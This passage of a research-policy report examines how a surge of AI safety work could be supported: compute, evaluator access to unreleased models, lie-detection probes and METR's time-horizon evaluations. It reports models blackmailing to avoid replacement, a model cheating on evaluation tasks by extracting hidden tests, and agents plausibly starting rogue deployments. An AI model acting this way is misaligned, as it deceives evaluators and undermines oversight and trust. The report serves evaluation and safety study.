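New capacity also takes time to install. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it took about three months from the delivery of its hardware to earn the first income from it. By late 2025 the wait was down to weeks. A reserve of researchers could avoid the wait by paying in advance for the right to use a set number of chips on a few days' notice, just as the ALERT proposal would keep money and managers ready.

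Chips rented this way suit research on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They can't run an unreleased model unless its developer lets the weights leave its own computers, and developers are becoming stricter about that. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* in the Indian newspaper Business Standard. Even inside a developer, then, a safety team that needs the newest model can use only the chips in those clusters.

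### Smaller experiments

Many safety questions do not need 250 chips. A team could split one of the example's four 250-chip slots into small runs, each using 25 chips for a day. Ten small runs would fit at once, or 70 a week, which is enough for ten researchers who each need seven. The pool would then support thirteen researchers instead of four, but the team could do only 39 large runs a quarter instead of 52.

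Similarly, in August 2026 OpenAI held off on its largest planned reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to check how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. Small runs are also good for training newcomers and for finding mistakes that would otherwise waste large runs.

Results from a small model may not hold for a large one. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A monitoring method that works on a weak model could therefore fail on the model that prompted the surge. A team eventually has to repeat its most important experiments at full scale, and the number of large runs available limits how many findings it can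 confirm.

The same uncertainty produced two opposite elasticity estimates for AI research in general. A team preparing for a surge can deal with it by sorting its research questions before the new staff arrive. Newcomers can take the questions that a small or older model can answer, and the team can reserve its large runs for results that would change what the developer does.

### Chips freed by a pause

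If a developer delays a large training run, the chips reserved for it become available. A six-week delay to a 50,000-chip run, for example, would free enough compute for 1,200 of the 250-chip experiments. Using all of it would take 200 researchers, each running one experiment a week. People could then become the limiting input, and a staff surge would be most valuable during such a delay.

There is little sign that safety teams received a windfall of compute from the pauses of 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a limited and more secure way to execute code, then reviewed workloads one by one to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

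In mid-August, a significant number of workloads had not yet moved to environments that met the new security standard. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment workloads first, which implies that some of them had also been delayed. During the delay, safety teams were short of secure places to run experiments, and idle chips elsewhere in the company would not have helped them. The company's post gives no figure for chips transferred to safety research.

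OpenAI announced a wider pause in September. InfoCom reports that the company suspended both training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that the company says this hurt its competitive position. Safety researchers use much of their compute for evaluation, so a pause that includes it can leave them with less experimental work, even as it gives engineers time to repair the test environments.

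Anthropic slowed down over safety concerns instead. In late November its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for slowing AI development but against stopping it. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says that no specific security incident led to the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

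Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following. This is close to a surge inside one company, carried out by people who already know its tools. Much of the work they joined is security engineering, including fixing more than 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems, which probably requires far fewer chips than experiments on large models.

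It is less clear what happened to the chips. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic was using the delay to reallocate people and resources. He also acknowledged that smaller-scale internal research was continuing and would make up some of the lost time. Some of the chips meant for pretraining may therefore have gone to that research, some to customers and some to safety experiments. Anthropic has given no breakdown in either account.

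The Tech Trenches commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders cannot check the delay itself either, because Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. It still believes that something moved, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk.

Anthropic has also adopted a rule that could help safety teams get compute without pausing training. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work is exempt. During those two weeks, safety researchers would not have to compete with capabilities researchers for the chips that run the new model. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety.

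## Access to unreleased models

A safety team with plenty of chips still cannot study a model if the developer won't give the team access. If a crisis concerns one unreleased model, the number of people with accounts on it limits how many can usefully join the work. The permissions the developer gives those accounts matter almost as much.

### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides access into what testers can do with a model, what its developer tells them about it, and how much time they get. The paper is about testing whether a model could help with things like cyberattacks or biological weapons, but the categories fit most research on closed models.

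A tester with black-box access sends inputs and reads outputs. The developer can make testing much more informative, without exposing the model's internal workings, by showing the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), supplying a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse harmful requests, and switching off the filters that block dangerous questions and answers.

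Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals. The tester may see some activations, or log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. She may also be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on her own data). With white-box access, she sees all the activations and the gradients, which show how small internal changes would affect the result. She can also fine-tune with her own training objective. The weights can stay on the developer's servers throughout.

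| Access before release | Research it permits | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tests of the public product after release, with its filters and rate limits in place | Findings come too late to affect the release |
| Black-box | Finding dangerous abilities and ways around safeguards by trial and error, and reading the chain of thought for signs of deliberate underperformance | Unreliable for finding backdoors (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off) |
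| Grey-box | Measuring behaviours with fewer samples, and fine-tuning to bring out abilities that the model does not normally show | Only a partial view of the internals |
| White-box | Interpretability, attacks that alter activations directly, and searches for hidden behaviours | Highest risk of leaks |

Log-probabilities can replace much of the repeated testing that rare behaviours otherwise require. If a behaviour depends on a single token, such as "yes" instead of "no", a tester with log-probabilities can read its probability from one attempt. They help less with an agent that works for hours, because its behaviour depends on thousands of tokens.

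Internal information covers the training data, how the developer sets up the model for use, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. This information can show outsiders where to look and keep them from repeating work. For example, METR reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it had five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

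Testers need enough time to use the access they get. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. They write that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests.

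One paper proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators. The lowest, black-box access with basic information, might suit a minor update to an existing model. The middle level, grey-box access with more detailed information, might suit a large jump in ability. The paper suggests developers could already provide this level. The highest level, for the biggest jumps, is white-box access with full internal reports and more than 20 business days. As of January 2026, the paper found no outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model.

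Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a related scale with four levels of confidence in an audit. At the lower levels auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest level auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the first level, and they consider the top two technically and organisationally out of reach for now. A surge of auditors would not change that, because nobody has yet developed the necessary methods and company arrangements.

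### Why developers hold back

Developers worry first about trade secrets. Even log-probabilities can reveal some, because researchers have used them to work out details of a commercial model's architecture. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that outsiders with ordinary access to a model's outputs can extract training data, train a rival model to imitate it, or find ways around its safeguards.

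A second worry is the security of the weights, since a skilled attacker with enough activations and gradients might reconstruct part of a model. A helpful-only version is also dangerous because a malicious tester could ask it to help with a cyberattack. The third worry is privacy, because training data and usage records can contain personal information.

Charnock and colleagues think developers could control most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements, reading rooms and interfaces that never release the weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on site, or giving auditors AI-written summaries.

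These safeguards create a problem for a surge, because the developer's staff must set them up and supervise them. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may lack staff with the right experience, or that experienced staff may have no time, which is even more likely in an emergency.

Two measures under discussion in 2026 could tighten the limit further. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an October report based partly on unnamed sources, describes proposals to have employees watch evaluators who work inside a company and to bar those evaluators from working at another company at the same time. Under the first, every extra outside team would need an employee to watch it. The second would stop the small pool of experienced evaluators from covering several developers at once, which they might need to do if a dangerous ability appeared in several companies' models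 within weeks.

### Trading access for data and compute

Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor can make up for a lack of deeper access with more data or compute. In their simulations, the auditor trains a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out the audit. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many of the model's responses it learned from, and the probe's size, which is their measure of compute. They trained 64 probes for each combination, each with different random choices.

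They then drew contour lines through the combinations that performed equally well. If a line runs from little access and much data to much access and little data, the auditor can substitute one for the other, but she can't if more data makes no difference at a given level of access.

They ran this on three audit tasks:

| Audit task | Models audited | Effect of more data | Effect of more access | Effect of a larger probe |
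|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Detecting manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Rarely helps |
| Detecting lies | Four open-weight language models | Score rises by 0.17 without activations, by 0.06 with them | Score rises by 0.13 with the first layer, by 0.01 or less with each further layer | Score rises by at most 0.035 |

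The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. An auditor can calculate it from outputs alone, so seeing inside the model adds little, and her main limit is the number of responses she can average.

In the manipulation task, the auditor asks for the model's answer to one input and a dishonest developer returns its answer to another. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no predictions scores about 0.50, however much data or compute it has. In the production function, the elasticity of substitution at that level of access is therefore zero.

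The score rises by 0.08 when the probe also takes in the number behind each prediction, and adding the last layer of activations raises it by another 0.06. The middle layer adds almost nothing, but the layer closest to the input adds 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers lose.

The lie-detection task is closest to AI safety research. Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Each model had to label a statement as true or false, and some were instructed to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

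The probe scored 0.90 when trained on 3,000 transcripts without activations, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer of activations, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Thirty times as much data therefore nearly made up for the missing layer. This tradeoff depended on the model, though. Probes given only the text of the reply scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, and Mistral was the one model for which more data could make up for missing layers.

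Probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. In some of these, a model denied knowing something when a user stated a harmful purpose. In others, it gave a different answer than it gives under neutral conditions, or contradicted its established self-description. With the most data and full access, probes averaged 0.99 on the familiar kind and 0.67 on the new ones. When the lie was a changed answer, they scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing.

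Training on more transcripts usually made the probe slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lies, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average once it had access to activations. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probe learned features specific to one kind of lie, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive. Making the probe 25 times larger raised its score on new lies by only 0.03. If a crisis involved a new form of deception, neither deeper access nor more data on familiar kinds would be enough. Training on more varied examples of lying might help more, and newcomers could help write them.

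### When one input can replace another

More queries can replace deeper access only when the outputs already contain the information the researcher wants. Otherwise, she needs access to the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues write that the different aspects of access do not appear to substitute for one another. For example, backdoors are very hard to find without white-box access, however much a tester knows about the training data. But they suggest that log-probabilities or better information could partly make up for a short testing period.

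The two papers disagree less than this wording suggests. The manipulation result supports Charnock and colleagues, and the lie-detection result shows partial substitution. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team with only ordinary access did not.

The exchange can also fail because an auditor who needs thirty times as many transcripts has to collect them, and a strict rate limit may prevent that. Auditors with limited access therefore often have limited data too.

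The experiments provide only limited evidence about frontier systems. The classifiers in the first two tasks take only five numbers as input. The language models are real, but their developers have published them, and the lies come from a benchmark in which every reply already has a label. Nobody has such labels for a new model that deceives its developer in an unfamiliar way. The contour charts also show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, so they probably overstate the probes' performance.

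The experiments also don't cover agents that work for hours or models that recognise a test and behave better during it. They test access only up to activations, not weights, training data or internal documents. The method requires every level of access, so an outsider can't use it on a closed model to work out how much access to ask for. A developer could, and the results would give both sides a better basis than intuition for negotiating access.

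### The newest models or open-weight ones

Access to unreleased models would matter less if researchers could do the same work on open-weight models. Anyone with enough chips can examine every part of those models without permission or a time limit.

Leading developers have argued that safety research needs the most capable systems. Anthropic's 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety* cites the need for safety research on frontier systems as a major reason the company exists. Sam Altman wrote the same year that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Both companies have a commercial interest in this view because they sell such models. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only above a certain level of ability, so a weaker model can be a poor substitute.

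Critics reply that much safety research does not depend on the newest models. Theory needs no model, and teams can develop most interpretability methods or run experiments with planted flaws on open-weight models. Open-weight models have also shown some alarming behaviour. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed models in a fictional company where they could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, blackmailed the person in 79% of the main test runs.

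One example from a developer is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 to train a model to reason about written safety rules before answering. The method requires a model that can reason well, and OpenAI developed it on its own o1 models, which were then among the most advanced.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old and compares only publicly available models. In a crisis, the gap that matters is larger, because a developer's strongest internal model may be well ahead of anything it has released. A lag of several months could last for most of a short crunch period.

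Open-weight models are therefore best for developing methods, and unreleased models for checking whether those methods work on the models that matter most. As with small and large experiments, newcomers could do the first part, for instance by building and comparing lie detectors, while a few people with accounts test the best ones on the unreleased model. This test is necessary because a detector's performance can change a lot from one model to another, as the difference between Gemma and Mistral shows.

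### Short tests over a shared connection

Outside testers who do get access to an unreleased model often can't use it much. In July 2026, some told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they were getting far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers also often share a single rate-limited connection, so they soon reach the cap and can't run large tests before the model comes out.

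Suppose that during a surge the shared connection allows 1 million tokens a minute and each test of an AI agent uses 2 million. Running day and night for five days, the testers can complete 3,600 tests. If four organisations share the connection equally, each gets 900. An organisation that sees no dangerous behaviour in its 900 tests can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the behaviour occurs less than about once in 300 attempts.

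Four weeks, roughly the 20 business days in the EU code, would allow each organisation 5,040 tests and lower that limit to about once in 1,700. If every organisation doubled its staff during the five days, each could still run only 900 tests, though the new staff could choose better tests and read the transcripts more carefully.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the short windows, limited connections and expensive tests all arise because companies let outsiders test their private models voluntarily, and "you have to stay on their good side." If he is right, more testers or better tools would not help much, because the developer could still decide how much of either to let in. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) similarly describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess.

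Chan's explanation fits the short windows better than the rate limits. A company legally required to admit testers would still have to take chips from its own teams or customers to serve them. It could promise each tester a minimum number of tokens, but most testers currently have no way to insist on one.

A longer window before release may also come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training and internal testing, because a capable model with harmful aims could do damage at those stages. Earlier testing would spread a surge's work over months and avoid a rush in the last few days before release, but it would require developers to give outsiders access to unfinished models, which they guard most closely.

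### How long access takes to arrange

METR's first Frontier Risk Report gives the best public evidence of lead time. For this pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used AI internally. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

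METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a four-week assessment that ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and wrote the public report after the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. Participants received a draft one week before the planned publication date. METR's *Featured Research* gives the publication date as 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment ended.

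| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Negotiating the agreements | Before 16 February; METR's summary does not give a length |
| Assessment | Four weeks |
| Private reports, company approval, writing and final notice | Nine weeks in total |
| Start of assessment to publication | 13 weeks |

METR does not separate the companies' approval time from its own writing time, so it is unclear how much time a larger staff would have saved. The negotiation was complicated enough to need outside lawyers. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on structuring and negotiating the agreements, describes the result as more than 300 pages long.

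METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), this conclusion did not need the caveats of earlier projects because of the depth of access and breadth of analysis.

In return for this access, METR let any company leave the pilot without public notice before approving its information for the report. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. They had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier arrangements. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected some decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions.

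Thirteen weeks is too long for many emergencies, and a team starting from nothing would also have to negotiate access. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 and could probably arrange it faster because the companies now have a precedent to follow. But Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant such access through individually written contracts, so each new evaluator may have to start again. Access can come faster under pressure, as it did after the Hugging Face attack, when outside investigators were working at OpenAI within weeks. Still, a reserve that plans to study unreleased models should sign its agreements in advance.

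### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator avoids some of these delays by working inside the developer. On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with employee-like access, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. At the end of that month, the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The one-page accord is voluntary and, as Reuters notes, does not specify how the reviews should work.

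In September, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. It was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. OpenAI did not announce its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the research lab Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire until 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's pledge.

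According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the assessors will get what each evaluation needs from the resources its own researchers use. These include model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, training and evaluation data, and conversations with staff. The terms vary a good deal among the four firms. Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) compares the terms of all four.

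| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may interview and may withhold information for security, trade-secret or technical reasons |
| METR | Separate assessments of alignment and monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own October proposal |
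| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment evaluations catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance |
| Goodfire | Analysing models during training to find and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems; its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish findings |

Goodfire's methods normally need activations, so its agreement with OpenAI may give an outside organisation the white-box access to a closed model that Charnock and colleagues could not find in January. OpenAI has not published enough detail to confirm this.

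Critics say this falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of them seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees can tell assessors what they are missing. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. thezvi thinks the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge but welcomes it, because OpenAI acted voluntarily and the assessors are credible.

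AI developers' employees may also hesitate to help outside evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them said they believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Either way, evaluators who arrive in a crisis depend on employees who feel free to explain what they know.

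The two companies and the evaluators also disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But according to Reuters' sources, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October because they feared that reports would reveal trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

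Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts only confidential information and does not seek approval over full reports, and that evaluators may say whether it made major redactions. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

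Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators matters for a surge because most organisations joining one would be new. If evaluators cannot publish a finding or share it outside the developer, teams elsewhere may use scarce time and compute rediscovering it.

Legislation could replace some of these negotiations with a right of access. Goyal and colleagues cite the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, as an example of federal proposals to require audits of frontier AI companies. For emergency work, an audit law would need to set a deadline for opening accounts, a minimum rate limit and a minimum testing period. Otherwise, evaluators would still have to negotiate these terms, as they do now.

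## Evaluation tasks, test environments and software

Evaluators with access to an unreleased model also need evaluation infrastructure (tasks, test environments, scoring programs and the software that runs them). Building it takes several different kinds of work, and a staff surge would speed up only some of them.

METR's time-horizon suite is a useful case because METR has described both how it works and where it fails. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon measures difficulty rather than the agent's working time, and agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

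To find the horizon, METR gives a model many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours, h is the horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. METR needs both successes and failures to locate h, so the suite no longer gives a reliable estimate once a model completes nearly every task in it.

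| Step | Would more people help? | Would more compute help? | What takes time regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking tasks | Yes, if they know the subject | No | A trial attempt at each task |
| Timing human experts | Yes, up to one person per attempt | No | The length of the longest task |
| Building an isolated environment | A few engineers | No | Security testing |
| Connecting a new model | Hardly | Hardly | Waiting for the developer |
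| Running the model | No | Yes | The slowest single run |
| Scoring and checking for cheating | Yes | A little, for automated first checks | Settling disputed cases |

### Writing and checking tasks

A task in METR's suite must be self-contained, define success exactly and have a result that a program can check. The blog emptysqua.re describes one that involves speeding up a Python program with a GPU, which takes a specialist about eight hours. Twenty people can each write a separate task at the same time, so the work is easy to divide among staff.

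Many tasks turn out to be faulty. METR (2026) released a second version of the suite in January, after reviewing the 170 tasks in the first. It removed 15, rewrote the definitions of 40 and corrected only the human time for another 13. It had already used the first version for published results, and it dropped or rewrote about a third of the tasks. The usual problems were confusing descriptions, tasks that were easy to cheat on, and errors in the scoring programs.

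METR also added 73 tasks, bringing the total to 228. All 73 came from an existing collection and had since passed METR's quality checks. This suggests that checking tasks was at least as big an obstacle as writing them. Checking needs people who have seen tasks fail before, and a surge of task writers could leave these checkers with a long queue.

Widely used public benchmarks have similar flaws. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems that developers had long used to compare models. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI's June 2026 update to its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

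These errors do more damage as models improve. Suppose 25 of 500 tasks are broken and impossible to pass. A model that solves 60% of the sound tasks fails the other 190 and all 25 broken ones, so about 12% of its failures come from broken tasks. A model that solves 97% of the sound tasks fails about 14, and broken tasks then cause 64% of its failures. An evaluator studying the stronger model would spend most of her time on failures that reveal nothing about the model.

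AI systems cannot yet take over the design work. METR asked models to design evaluations for its own use, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article. However, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this exercise, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

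### Timing human experts

METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years of experience, to attempt the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For long tasks, it has mostly relied on estimates instead. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take a person eight hours or more, compared with six of 14 in the first version.

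A team that wants to time three experts on each of 20 tasks that take 40 hours needs 60 attempts and 2,400 expert hours, which is more than a year's work for one person. Sixty experts could finish in one working week, but adding more would not make it faster, because each attempt takes one person a full week at normal hours. If the experts find that some tasks are faulty, those tasks need a second week. If one attempt in three fails, the team needs about 90 attempts and 3,600 hours, and it can finish in one week only if it starts the spare attempts at the same time as the others.

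Three timings per task are too few for a precise estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that an error as large as the usual difference between people would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 if it ran in the same direction on every task. If individual times vary by about that factor, the average of three is still uncertain by a factor of 2.3^(1/√3), or about 1.6. A task measured at 40 hours could easily be a 25-hour or a 65-hour task. Twelve timings would narrow the range to between 31 and 51 hours, at four times the cost.

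Random errors of this kind largely cancel out over many tasks, and allowing for them in the same reanalysis widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. METR's averages also leave out people who gave up, which may create a bias that does not cancel out. These people would probably have needed longer than those who finished, so the tasks may look easier than they are. Counting the failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. But in a note from March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the human times might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the cut could be anywhere from zero to 60%. The two corrections address different problems, so both could be right. AI wrote almost all the code for the LessWrong analysis, so its exact figures need checking.

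ErnestScribbler found the rate of progress much more reliable than the horizons themselves. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

A surge could often skip measuring how long people take to complete evaluation tasks. METR needs these times to compare models released years apart on one scale. A developer that wants to know whether its new model can break into a bank's network needs a realistic copy of such a network, but it doesn't need to know how long a person would take. Skipping the timing would also leave experienced programmers and security specialists free for research during an emergency, since those qualified to do the timed tasks are mostly the people a surge would want to recruit.

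### Running and scoring the model

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators first set up access to a new model and learn how it behaves. With an unreleased model, this includes setting up access controls and fixing problems with an unfamiliar interface. They then try the model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and passes its commands to the test environment. A poor scaffold can make a model score below its actual ability.

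METR then launches six separate runs of each task, about 1,000 in all. In theory these take about a day, but METR often has to restart them because the software breaks or a task needs fixing. Afterward, evaluators check for cheating and for runs that hit their token limit, and several people review the suspicious cases. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR says it measures some models late and others not at all because its capacity is limited.

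More compute would therefore save little time. Suppose the process takes ten working days, and the runs take one of them. Ten times as much compute would reduce the total to 9.1 days at best. If better software and sounder tasks halved the other nine days, the total would be 5.5 days.

Extra runs of the same tasks are also a poor substitute for new tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated runs are informative only for the last group. Adding tasks improves the estimate much more. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon with the first version of the suite and 2.3 times with the larger one.

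The last step, checking for cheating, has become the hardest. METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the environment or uses a forbidden strategy. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard scaffold. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs.

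| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the suite's reliable range |

Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

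With a little training, newcomers could help review transcripts. But extra reviewers could not have turned these results into one reliable horizon, because a run in which the model cheated does not show whether it could have solved the task honestly. A reliable horizon would require tasks without the loophole, which someone has to write and check before the model arrives. METR also believes that prompts and the wording of instructions affect how often models cheat, so newcomers who write their own prompts may get results that cannot be compared with earlier ones.

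### The price of harder tests

METR has updated the suite since January. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and on 20 November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people much longer, and more open-ended tasks whose success a program cannot check. Faisal reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

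The new suite only partly solves the old problem. Most of its human completion times are still estimates, and few of its tasks call for judgement. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify." They also need expert scorers, so a surge of qualified people would help directly, as long as they could agree on what a good answer looks like.

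Cybersecurity tests have a more unusual cost, because their developers may have to buy software flaws to test models on. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a "hard mode" version of a popular benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, his company would have to buy such flaws on the exploit market. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid against other buyers. At those prices, the flaws alone for a 30-flaw benchmark would cost $1.5 million to $3 million. Each flaw would also become much less useful as a test once the software's maker fixed it or a description of it entered a model's training data.

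A frontier company dismissed Canal's concern and told him that its model could use the open internet to find new flaws. That would save the money, but it could mean testing a model's hacking skills on systems whose owners had not agreed to it.

Compute is the other growing expense, and Axios reports that it is making accurate security benchmarks too expensive to build. If an agent works four times as fast as a person, testing one model with six runs on each of 20 tasks that take a person 40 hours would require 1,200 hours of agent time. Running everything in parallel would take ten hours, but few outside testers have high enough rate limits to do that.

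Some designs avoid part of this cost. Epoch AI and METR built MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent must recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. Because the original program already exists, evaluators can check the copy against it cheaply, even when the job would take a person weeks. METR reports that current agents can complete some tasks of that length. The method works only for tasks with a known right answer, and METR found agents much weaker at strategic judgement.

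### When a shared environment fails

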